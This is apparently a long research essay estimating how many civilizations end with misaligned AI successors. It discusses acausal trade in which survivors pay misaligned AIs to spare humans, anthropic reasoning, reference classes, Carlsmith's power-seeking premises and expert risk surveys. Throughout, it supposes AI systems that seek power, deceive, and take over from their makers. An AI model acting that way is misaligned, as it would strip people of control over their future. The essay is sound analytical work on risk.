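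The plan needs somebody to succeed and pay for the planets. One candidate is humanity itself, in other branches. If a share s of the branches succeeds, measured by weight, and an AI values resources equally in every branch, then the most the survivors can buy from the AIs in the failed branches is

s / (1 − s)

of those AIs' resources, even if they spend everything they have. If 20% of branches succeed, this is a quarter. If one in a billion does, it is about a billionth, which is still trillions of stars.

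The number 75 comes from the other end of this scale. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares compares a single star system's share of the reachable universe to the chance of about 75 coin tosses all landing heads, which is 2⁻⁷⁵, or roughly 1 in 38 billion trillion. If the successful branches weigh less than that, they can't obtain even one star for the failed branches through trade.

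Soares said he meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as a threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate of the share of branches that survive, which is how Matolcsi had read it. His guesses about survival depended on when the branches divide. If people can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming, he thought the share that survives is far below the threshold. For branches that divide in 2024, his best guess was that if Earth is doomed, more than 75 quantum coin flips would have to change to save it, but he said he hadn't thought about this much. For a split 50 years earlier, he thought 75 would very likely be enough, because changing a few chance events that long ago changes who is born.

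So Soares expected near-copies of Earth to share its fate, because if a civilization is nowhere near able to solve the problem, a slightly different version of it won't be either. As a very rough rule, he suggested that the number of lucky flips needed is about equal to the amount of information the civilization lacks about how to build an aligned AI.

Matolcsi thought the world was more chaotic than that. He wrote that a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt the production of advanced chips, or that the president of El Salvador could hear a good pitch for designer babies and allow experiments that turn out to work. The attack would give people more time to find the missing information, and the experiments might produce people better able to find it.

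The arithmetic supports Matolcsi here. A one-in-a-thousand lucky event is about as likely as ten coin flips all landing heads. Even if Earth had needed seven independent events of that kind, the chance of getting all seven would be about 38 times the threshold of 2⁻⁷⁵. But luck that only gives a civilization more time doesn't help if it would fail however long it had.

He also asked why the count should start from the present, since the successful civilization only has to be similar enough to have the same idea about simulations and could have split off 200 years ago. Soares agreed that earlier branches are more likely to include survivors, but thought those survivors would be less likely to rescue this particular Earth, because they would have many more lost populations to choose from and less reason to feel that any of them was their own. People can be very particular about who counts as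 their own. Soares had watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

#### Whether the pessimism is consistent

Matolcsi then accused Soares of inconsistency. Soares's own birth depended on quantum chance. If all the chance events of the last 50 years together can't change humanity's prospects by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then his life's work can't have changed them by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

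Greenblatt put numbers on a version of this argument. Suppose Soares is 35, and that the probability of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher without him. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so one bit of luck can lower the probability of takeover by at least one in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. The same reasoning works over ten years. If about ten bits of luck would spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work in a 20-year career, that week would lower the probability by about one in 10 trillion.

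Soares answered that he didn't know which way the outcome was determined, and that even in a fully deterministic universe he would still try to survive if he didn't know whether he would. He agreed that his choices mattered because in some possible worlds they could change the result.

An example with invented numbers shows that Soares can consistently believe both that his work is worth doing and that a failed Earth would probably have almost no successful near-copies. Suppose he gives a 50% chance that alignment is hopeless for humanity, a 49% chance that humanity will manage it whatever he does, and a 1% chance that it is a close call. His work helps only in a close call, where it improves the odds by one in 100 million. On average, then, it improves them by one in 10 billion, which is Greenblatt's figure. Yet if Earth fails, the reason is about 99% likely to be that alignment was hopeless,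 and in that case the share of branches that succeed could be far below 2⁻⁷⁵.

The inconsistency argument averages over logical possibilities and then treats the result as a share of branches, which is the same mistake as reading a 20% chance for Earth as 20% of branches. Greenblatt noticed this and called his argument a bit messy because it takes an expectation over logical facts when the question is about quantum branches, though he thought it was roughly right. The argument does show that Soares can't both be certain that Earth is hopeless and think his work is worthwhile. But Soares wasn't certain, and he said his remarks about dead branches applied only if Earth was in fact doomed.

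### What correlated failures do to insurance

If near-copies of Earth fail along with it, help would have to come from more distant civilizations. Greenblatt was more interested in this possibility. Civilizations that don't yet know whether they will succeed could, in effect, insure one another. Each would resolve that, if it succeeds, it will compensate the misaligned AIs of failed civilizations for sparing their makers. This would be a form of acausal trade, so the civilizations would not need to communicate or sign a contract.

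Insurance works badly when everyone makes a claim at once. A fire insurer can pay its claims because few houses burn in any one year, but a company that insures only the houses in one valley against floods may have to pay for all of them on the same day.

Suppose a thousand civilizations with equal resources join. If Ana is right, about 500 survive and 500 fail, so there is one survivor to cover each failure. Ben expects one of two results. If alignment is fairly easy, 950 survive and 50 fail, so there are 19 survivors to cover each failure. If it is very hard, 50 survive and 950 fail, so each survivor has to cover 19 failures.

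From the point of view of a civilization that has just failed, there is a 95% chance that it is in the very hard case, where it can count on only 1/19 of a survivor. There is a 5% chance that it is in the fairly easy case, where it has 19. The average is

0.95 × 1/19 + 0.05 × 19 = 1

which is exactly what Ana expects. So correlation doesn't reduce the average amount of help available to a failed civilization, but it puts nearly all of that help where few civilizations need it.

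Even a small share of a survivor may be plenty, because the price could be very low. Matolcsi estimates that sparing a planet might delay an AI's expansion into space by a year, and that a year's delay would cost it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. Greenblatt likewise thought that one part in 100 million should be enough to keep humans from being killed. If a share s of civilizations succeeds when alignment is very hard, each survivor has to pay

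(1 − s) / s × 1/100,000,000

of its resources to cover all the failures. The table compares this with the correlation, on the assumption that alignment is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy and that a share s fails if it is fairly easy.

| Share that succeeds if alignment is very hard | Correlation between outcomes | What each survivor must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | One part in 5 million |
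| One in a thousand | 0.996 | One part in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 0.999996 | 1% |
| One in 100 million | 0.99999996 | Everything |

A correlation of 0.81 is nearly harmless to the insurance scheme here. At 0.996 the insurance still requires few resources, but at 0.99999996, which is almost the same correlation, it requires more than the successful civilizations can provide. The difference depends on how many civilizations succeed in the bad case, and an overall credence contains almost no information about that.

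This also affects how to read Greenblatt's figures. He guessed that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources, and thought that rescue would still take fairly few resources if the share were only one in a thousand. The table supports his estimate of what rescue would take. But a guess of one half could reflect a belief like Ana's, a belief like Ben's, or the belief that evolved life keeps either everything or nothing. If it keeps nothing, nobody is left to provide the resources for a rescue.

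In another comment, Soares wrote that the premiums looked high to him because failures are correlated across the members. He also listed obstacles unrelated to correlation, such as other bidders who want the AI to do something else with the planet. His best guess was that the insurance mattered far less than the chance that aliens near the edge of the AI's territory would buy stored copies of human minds for their own reasons.

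An insurer can reduce the risk of correlated claims by covering a wider variety of members, as a flood insurer does by selling policies in many valleys. Matolcsi proposes something similar. He suggests that some of the simulated societies should be worse coordinated and less prepared than the one running them, so that an AI on a badly run planet would suspect that more competent civilizations exist and are watching. He considers this equivalent to civilizations promising, before they know how competent they are, to rescue the less competent if they turn out to be lucky themselves. The promise is useful only if competence varies enough for some civilizations to succeed when others fail.

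Variety among members weakens the scheme, which relies on them making the same decision. Matolcsi argued that if humans decide to contribute when they succeed, this is evidence that luckier civilizations will decide the same, so in a sense the decision helps to save the humans who fail. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child's decision may resemble the fireman's, but the child deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers who split off from humanity long ago, but not for genetic copies of people alive now, whose decisions should be strongly correlated with those of the people they rescue.

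Both have a point, and together their points make the scheme harder to run. Insurance works only if its members make similar decisions but have different outcomes. Near-copies of Earth would make the same decisions as Earth but would probably fail when Earth fails. A hive species on a distant planet might well succeed where humans fail, but whether it would use its resources to rescue a species it has never met is much harder to predict. The best partners would presumably reason much as humans do while being far more patient or better coordinated, and nobody knows how common they are.

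Variety among civilizations doesn't help if the logical fact they all face is too difficult for any of them, because they then all fail for the same reason. Similarly, the 1,280 players who guess the same digit all lose if it is wrong, except for the ten or so who are saved by their coins.

Matolcsi offered Soares a bet, to be decided by a panel of judges, and Soares conceded part of his case while they were working out the terms. He had argued that survivors would waste most of their payments because they couldn't tell failed civilizations that had really existed from ones that were merely plausible. Matolcsi convinced him that survivors could get around this, for instance by waiting for life to evolve in their own territory and intervening when that life was about to launch a misaligned AI. Soares also granted that the share of aliens who would pay because of something like a contractual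 obligation is "not vanishingly small". He did not withdraw his claim that failures are correlated, and the bet would have been a poor way to settle that claim, because the judges would have known no more than he did about how hard alignment is.

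## What one civilization can reveal about the others

Humans know only one civilization in detail, and it is still building its most powerful machines. They haven't yet seen the outcome there or anywhere else. Using Earth to estimate how often civilizations fail at alignment therefore requires an assumption about how closely the others resemble it.

### The mediocrity principle

The mediocrity principle is the rule that one should assume one's own case is typical unless there is evidence otherwise. It has a good record in astronomy, where Earth turned out not to be the centre of the universe. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) uses it to argue that the lack of any sign of aliens probably has a mundane explanation, rather than an exotic one such as aliens keeping humanity in a zoo.

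Riché applies the principle to the far future in his series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (2025). Based on it, he hypothesizes that other civilizations would use their resources about as well as humanity. He expects that arguments strong enough to justify a very different estimate will be very hard to find. Even if humans are odd in some way, nobody can predict how that oddity will affect what their descendants do.

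By this reasoning, Earth's estimated chance of failure should differ from that of other civilizations only if there is reason to think both that something about humans or their situation is unusual and that it makes alignment harder or easier. The sun may be unusual. It will last about 10 billion years, whereas the dimmest stars can last for trillions, so if their planets can support life, most civilizations will arise there, long after humans. But nobody knows whether starting early around a bright star helps with alignment. If it is equally likely to double the odds of failure or halve them, a 50% chance of failure becomes either 67% or 33%, which still averages 50%. Rivalry between nations very probably makes failure more likely, but nobody knows whether humans are more prone to it than most species.

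Known peculiarities should count where there is evidence on both points, even if that evidence isn't overwhelming. Suppose that quarrelsome species fail 60% of the time, peaceable ones fail 40% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone who is 80% sure that humans are quarrelsome should put Earth's chance of failure at 56% and the rate for civilizations in general at 50%. Soares's hunch that many species are better coordinated than humans is a similar claim that can be reasonable without being certain.

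William MacAskill raised a different objection to Riché in March 2025, in a written discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). MacAskill has some sympathy for the principle, but not for a "full-blooded" version of it. Suppose that Earth's future has a certain value, and that people could raise or lower this value if they all worked on it. It seems arbitrary to assign an alien civilization's future the same value that Earth happens to be heading for. He would instead compare humanity with a civilization drawn at random. If people can change how well the future goes, they should be able to conclude that they are doing quite a bit better or worse than that civilization.

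The same difficulty arises for failure rates. Suppose Earth has a 30% chance of failure if its governments hold AI development back and a 70% chance if they race. A treaty to hold back would make Earth safer but not other civilizations, although it may be some evidence that species like humans tend to sign such treaties. The failure rate for other civilizations has to be an average over those that hold back and those that race, so it will differ from Earth's own chance once Earth has done one or the other.

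Riché replied that the problem is small if the values people could bring about differ by less than about 1%. He expects larger differences only when people become much more certain of the effects of their actions, for instance if they choose the values of the first superintelligent AI. That may be a fair answer about the total value of the far future, which is very hard to predict. It is less convincing for the failure rate, because in the race model competition alone changes the chance of disaster by far more than 1%. The failure rate also concerns the choice of the first superintelligent AI's values, which is a case where Riché himself expects larger differences.

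In the same discussion, Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, asked whether releasing a misaligned AI wouldn't be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché answered that humanity and alien civilizations are random draws from the same group, each with some chance of aligning its AI, but a misaligned AI does not come from that group.

If humanity is a random draw from all AI-building civilizations, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of them by competence. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is in neither the top 5% nor the bottom 5%. Now suppose researchers discover that alignment is just slightly too hard for humans. If the difficulty is the same for everyone, the civilizations ranked at or below humanity fail, and their share is equally likely to be anything from almost none to almost all. Even complete knowledge of Earth's case would leave the failure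 rate highly uncertain, because it would contain no information about how competent the other civilizations are.

### Which class Earth belongs to

In slides on what observers can infer about AI, Carl Shulman asks what Earth is supposed to be typical of, and gives planets as the naive answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) explains that it arises when someone can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which they choose. For example, a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons can be classed with all 60-year-olds, with smokers of that age or with marathon runners of that age, and the chance of living to 90 may be different for each group.

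Earth also belongs to many classes. The table uses invented numbers for a thousand civilizations that build AI.

| Class that contains Earth | Civilizations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toolmaking species | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Social species with rival states | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Species that train neural networks | 600 | 140 | 23% |
| Species with rival states that train neural networks | 200 | 100 | 50% |

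The toolmakers include hive minds and species that thought for a million years before building anything, so their failure rate is a poor guide for a species in a hurry. Species with rival states fail more often because they race. Species that train neural networks fail less often, assuming that gradual progress gives them more chances to correct mistakes. But if the hidden goals of trained networks matter more than those extra chances, these species should fail more often than average, so it is unclear whether to adjust the rate up or down for them.

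We could use the narrowest class, which here gives 50%, but to decide where to stop narrowing we have to know which facts affect alignment, and that is most of what we wanted to find out. Humans also have ten fingers, written language and a large moon. If we add every such fact, the class eventually contains only Earth, and its failure rate is either 0 or 100%, depending on an outcome that nobody knows yet.

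This problem affects people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as credences. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling the number a credence doesn't help, because one still has to decide which objective considerations should constrain it.

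*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A bank that has made a million loans can check which facts about its borrowers predicted repayment, but someone estimating the failure rate among civilizations has no finished cases to check.

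Which civilizations to count when calculating a failure rate depends on the question being asked. Someone asking about all AI-building civilizations needs the first row of the table, whether or not Earth is typical of that class. Applying evidence from Earth to other civilizations is harder. A forecaster who knew that species much like humans fail 50% of the time, and assumed the same rate for all others, would overestimate the rate for toolmakers in general by 10 points and underestimate it for species with rival states by 20 points.

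### Observing from before the outcome

A selection effect is a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. People who survive a shipwreck may conclude that their prayers saved them, but those who prayed and drowned can't report that their prayers failed. One might suspect a similar bias here, since a civilization whose AI has killed everyone has no observers left.

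Humans do not yet know whether they will succeed at aligning AI. Civilizations that will succeed and civilizations that will fail both go through a stage when their people exist and no AI has taken over. On the face of it, then, humans being at this stage is very little evidence of how often civilizations succeed.

Some philosophers nevertheless think the number of observers matters. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, define the two leading rules for taking it into account. The self-sampling assumption is that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The self-indication assumption is that observers should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things being equal.

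They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By the self-sampling assumption, this is strong evidence for heads. Everyone is in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings you back to even odds.

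Civilizations can take the place of the coin. Suppose that either 10% or 90% of them succeed in aligning their AI, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A civilization that succeeds has 1,000 times as many observers after the outcome as before it, and one that fails has none afterward.

| For each civilization, on average | If 10% succeed | If 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Observers before the outcome | 1 | 1 |
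| Observers after the outcome | 100 | 900 |
| All observers | 101 | 901 |
| Share who live before the outcome | 1 in 101 | 1 in 901 |

Humans live before the outcome. If they reason as a random sample of all observers, they should consider this position more likely on the 10% hypothesis by a factor of

(1/101) / (1/901) = 901/101 ≈ 8.9

or about 9 to 1. Their credence in the 10% hypothesis rises from 50% to about 90%, and their credence that Earth will succeed falls from 50% to 18%, although they have learned nothing about AI. This is a relative of the Doomsday argument, which uses the same reasoning to predict that humanity won't last long.

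The self-indication assumption cancels the shift. The 90% hypothesis implies 901/101 times as many observers, so the assumption multiplies that hypothesis's odds by the same factor, making the two hypotheses equally likely again.

The 9 to 1 result depends on putting people alive today in the same reference class as the later observers. In a footnote about the coin toss, Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the class includes only people who have found that they are in the first ten rooms, the self-sampling assumption changes nothing. Similarly, if the class includes only observers who live before the outcome, all of them are in humanity's position on either hypothesis, and the odds stay even. Because no rule for choosing the class is agreed on, the result faces another version of the reference class problem.

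The size of the later population has a limited effect on the factor. With ten later observers for each earlier one, the factor is 10/2, or 5. With a billion, it is almost exactly 9. It cannot exceed 9 because one hypothesis has only nine times as many successes as the other.

The shift depends much more on whether failures leave no observers. In the same symposium, MacAskill gave a probability of at least 80% that there would be many conscious AIs if AI takes over. If these count as observers, and each failure produces as many observers as a success would, the total is 1,001 on both hypotheses and the shift disappears. Other participants expected a takeover by an AI that isn't conscious.

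A narrower reference class avoids the shift without requiring the self-indication assumption, which has strange consequences. According to Shulman and Bostrom, anyone who accepts that assumption and gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that this world is real.

The cancellation also requires the number of civilizations at humanity's stage to be the same under both hypotheses. But successful civilizations might settle planets where others would otherwise have evolved. In that case, there would be more civilizations at our stage if most of them failed, so the self-indication assumption would favour a high failure rate. Shulman and Bostrom describe the general form of this argument, in which the assumption favours explanations of why we see no other civilizations where the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves.

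But misaligned AIs could settle those planets too. Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by Katja Grace that AI might be better able to overcome the barriers to interstellar travel. If misaligned successors expand as fast as aligned ones, they prevent as many other civilizations from arising, and the empty sky is no evidence about which kind is more common. It would be evidence of frequent failure only if failed civilizations tended to leave behind nothing that spreads.

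### The parallel with human evolution

Shulman and Bostrom asked instead what human evolution shows about how hard it is to create intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without any foresight, human engineers should be able to produce it before long. But suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. All intelligent beings that evolved would still find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily.

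The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions in this case. If the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption gives no reason to prefer easy evolution to hard, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it produces that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who reasoned this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one.

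A civilization that had solved alignment would have the same trouble judging how hard alignment is as humans have judging how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. Its historians would find a record of problems solved just in time whether 90% of civilizations succeeded or one in a billion did, so the record would not be good evidence that such problems are usually solvable. Humans can judge the difficulty of alignment slightly better, because they don't yet know their own result and so can't mistake it for evidence.

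The bias doesn't affect some facts about evolution, because no observer's existence depends on them. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose that, before looking at Earth, we think echolocation is equally likely to evolve on 1% of relevantly similar planets or on all of them. Intelligent beings can exist without echolocating animals, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

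For the same reason, researchers look at intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line split from the human line about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves.

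This evidence has gaps. That wormlike ancestor already had nerve cells, which may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, and octopus brains, however clever, may be a poor starting point for anything like human intelligence. Shulman concludes that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor, or the hard step is the last one, from ape or crow intelligence to human intelligence, or the ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend.

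The nearest equivalent for alignment is evidence from similar problems that we could have failed to solve and still be here. If several developers independently removed deception from their models by different methods, this would count against the idea that doing so takes rare luck. But the developers would not be fully independent, because they would share a planet, a species and the invention of the neural network, much as octopuses and humans share nerve cells. Methods that work on today's models also might not extend to a superintelligence.

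### Whether the answer depends on the framework

A forum essay from 2026 argues that even a perfect reasoner could not settle the question with evidence of this kind. Astronomers who disagree about an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth will soon agree if they keep measuring its orbit, because each measurement bears directly on the answer. According to the essay, people who disagree about an unprecedented catastrophe such as an AI takeover disagree about which mechanism is at work, and their rival accounts fit everything that has happened so far.

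The mathematics is Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on theory A / chance of the evidence on theory B)

If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them, and the starting odds still stand. One principled way to set those odds is to favour simpler theories, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit it takes to write down. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, just as a recipe is shorter in a language that has a word for "béchamel". The choice of framework therefore determines whether the simpler theory is that AI turns on its makers by default or that institutions adapt and keep it under control.

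Suppose theory A implies that 10% of civilizations succeed and theory B implies that 90% do. In one language A is ten bits shorter, which makes it 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as B. In the other language B is ten bits shorter. Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence, each using a different language, would then put the chance that a civilization succeeds at about 10% and about 90%. The essay accepts that the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other limits their disagreement, but expects that number to be large for frameworks that divide up the world differently. The same news might even increase their disagreement. If an AI found hundreds of security flaws, one reasoner might see a new weapon and the other a new way to protect computers.

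The essay's second argument is that catastrophe is defined as a permanent loss, and whether a loss is permanent depends on the whole future, so no test that stops after a finite time can classify every possible future correctly. The same difficulty applies to the failure rate, because a misaligned successor is also permanent by definition. But this proves only that such a test will misclassify some cases. If a misaligned AI has ruled for a billion years, recording its rule as permanent will seldom be a mistake, and a few mistakes would hardly change the rate.

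The first argument is harder to answer. A reader of the essay imagined aliens whose planet no meteor has ever hit, and who see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They can predict the result from physics without having seen an impact before. The reader thinks disputes about AI likewise break down into smaller ones about algorithms, economics and politics, on which there is plenty of evidence. A reasoner with unlimited patience could even simulate a million civilizations, atom by atom, as they built superintelligence.

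The essay's author replied that the aliens already know how meteors work, whereas people dispute the mechanism for AI, and that unlimited computing power can't supply missing data. That is true, but less data seems to be missing than the essay implies. Both camps accept the same physics, and a trained network's behavior follows from physics and mathematics. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could therefore work out much of the answer from what people already know, whichever language it started with. Humans can't do that calculation, so their choice of framework affects their estimates, but this is mostly because their reasoning is limited, not because evidence is missing.

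An experiment on a real network does part of the calculation. The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree, before any test, on what each result would mean. Suppose they agreed to count it as four-to-one evidence for theory B if a model trained to be honest stayed honest after a large increase in its abilities. Five independent results of that kind would multiply the odds on theory B by 4⁵, or 1,024, enough to cancel a ten-bit disadvantage.

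## Turning estimates for Earth into a failure rate for civilizations

Few experiments of that kind exist yet, but many people have already estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity. These estimates cover only Earth. To turn them into a failure rate for civilizations, we have to work out which event each estimate describes and how other civilizations might differ from ours.

### What the estimates measure

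A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, but they had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

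The gap can be much wider between groups that already disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, among 22 forecasters and experts, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Individual estimates range from almost zero to almost one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such figures. She also misreports Hubinger's estimate as the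 chance of destruction by 2030, instead of by about 2036.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, without specifying a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could consistently agree with Hubinger, Irving and Williams. If they thought regulation or a slowdown was 80% likely, Williams's 70% would apply to the other 20% and contribute 14%. That is more than 10% within a decade, and the total could still reach 50% eventually.

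The estimates differ in the events they cover as well as the dates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's recent warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which does not necessarily mean that anyone would die.

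The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put several of these events to the same panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, the median expert gave these figures:

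| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither event is the same as a misaligned successor. An AI that took over without killing anyone would not count as a catastrophe here, but a plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help could. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets a lower bar for catastrophe, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

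People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In another 2023 survey, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they gave it as one chance in some number. Shendruk and Hinton are right that nobody measures these probabilities, but people who must decide whether to build something still have to act as if they had some probability in mind, and a rough estimate is easier to criticise when it is stated openly.

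Opinions about policy reveal even less about probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want that whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or 90%.

### Getting to the right event

The failure rate is the share of civilizations that end up with misaligned successors, however long that takes. It covers only civilizations that build AI more capable than themselves. Most published estimates need several adjustments before they give the probability of this outcome on Earth.

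Take an imaginary forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Suppose two of the ten points come from people using AI as a weapon, which leaves 8% for AI that takes over by itself. If she thinks half of all such takeovers would end in extinction, her probability of a takeover by 2100 is 16%. She adds four points for takeovers after 2100, which makes 20%. Finally, she thinks there is only an 80% chance that humans ever build AI capable of this, so the probability that they fail if they do build it is

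0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

Her estimate has gone from 10% to 25%, although nothing about other civilizations has entered the calculation yet.

The second adjustment can matter most. Greenblatt has guessed that only about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to literal extinction. If the forecaster used his figure instead of a half, her 8% would become 32%, and her final answer would become 45%. Irving can't both accept Greenblatt's figure and expect most of his own 50% chance of extinction to come from takeovers, because the probability of a takeover would then have to exceed 100%.

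Some takeovers should not count as failures. One of the 59 people in the February survey said they would not call a takeover disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Excluding such cases fits the definition of a misaligned successor well.

A few estimates assume that the AI exists. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Assuming human-level AI is close to the right condition, though such a machine might be unable to take over. The slow and rapid scenarios in the table are further from it. A world where AI is still only an assistant in 2030 might build a superintelligence in 2060, so the 2% for that world is neither the risk from building one nor the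 risk from never building one.

### What other civilizations share with Earth

The next step is to split the estimate into factors and decide which of them would be the same for other civilizations. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI lists six such factors as premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | On other planets |
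|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build very capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | Drops out, because the failure rate covers only civilizations that build it |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Drops out for the same reason |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look worth using | 40% | Mostly shared |
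| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | Varies with caution and testing |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% | Varies with how fast a species can respond |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Depends on what the makers want |

Multiplying all six gives about 5%, although Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Leaving out the first two premises gives about 10%, the probability that Earth fails if it builds such AI. The makers' goals still matter a little, since the last premise would be false for the alien who wants only computronium.

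Suppose the third premise is entirely a logical fact, so that it is true for every civilization or for none. If every other civilization were like Earth in the remaining respects, the failure rate would then be

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25%

if the premise is true, and zero if it is false. The second figure is too low, since some careless builders would fail even at an easier task. But a 10% credence for Earth has turned into a 40% chance that a quarter of civilizations fail and a 60% chance that hardly any do.

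Other civilizations won't all be like Earth, so the last step is to replace Earth's values with a range. Suppose half of civilizations are careless, with a 95% chance of letting a power-seeking system do enormous damage and a 70% chance of then losing control for good. The other half are careful, with chances of 35% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Earth's. But if the third premise is true, 63% of the careless civilizations fail and only 3% of the careful ones do. The overall failure rate is then 33% instead of 25%, because the civilizations most likely to start a disaster are also the worst at stopping one. Multiplying the two averages leaves this out, so an estimate based on a list of factors needs to account for which of them tend to occur together.

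*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some AIs have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

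The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity needs only one of them to hold. To find the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were 50%, the probability of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. They argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk.

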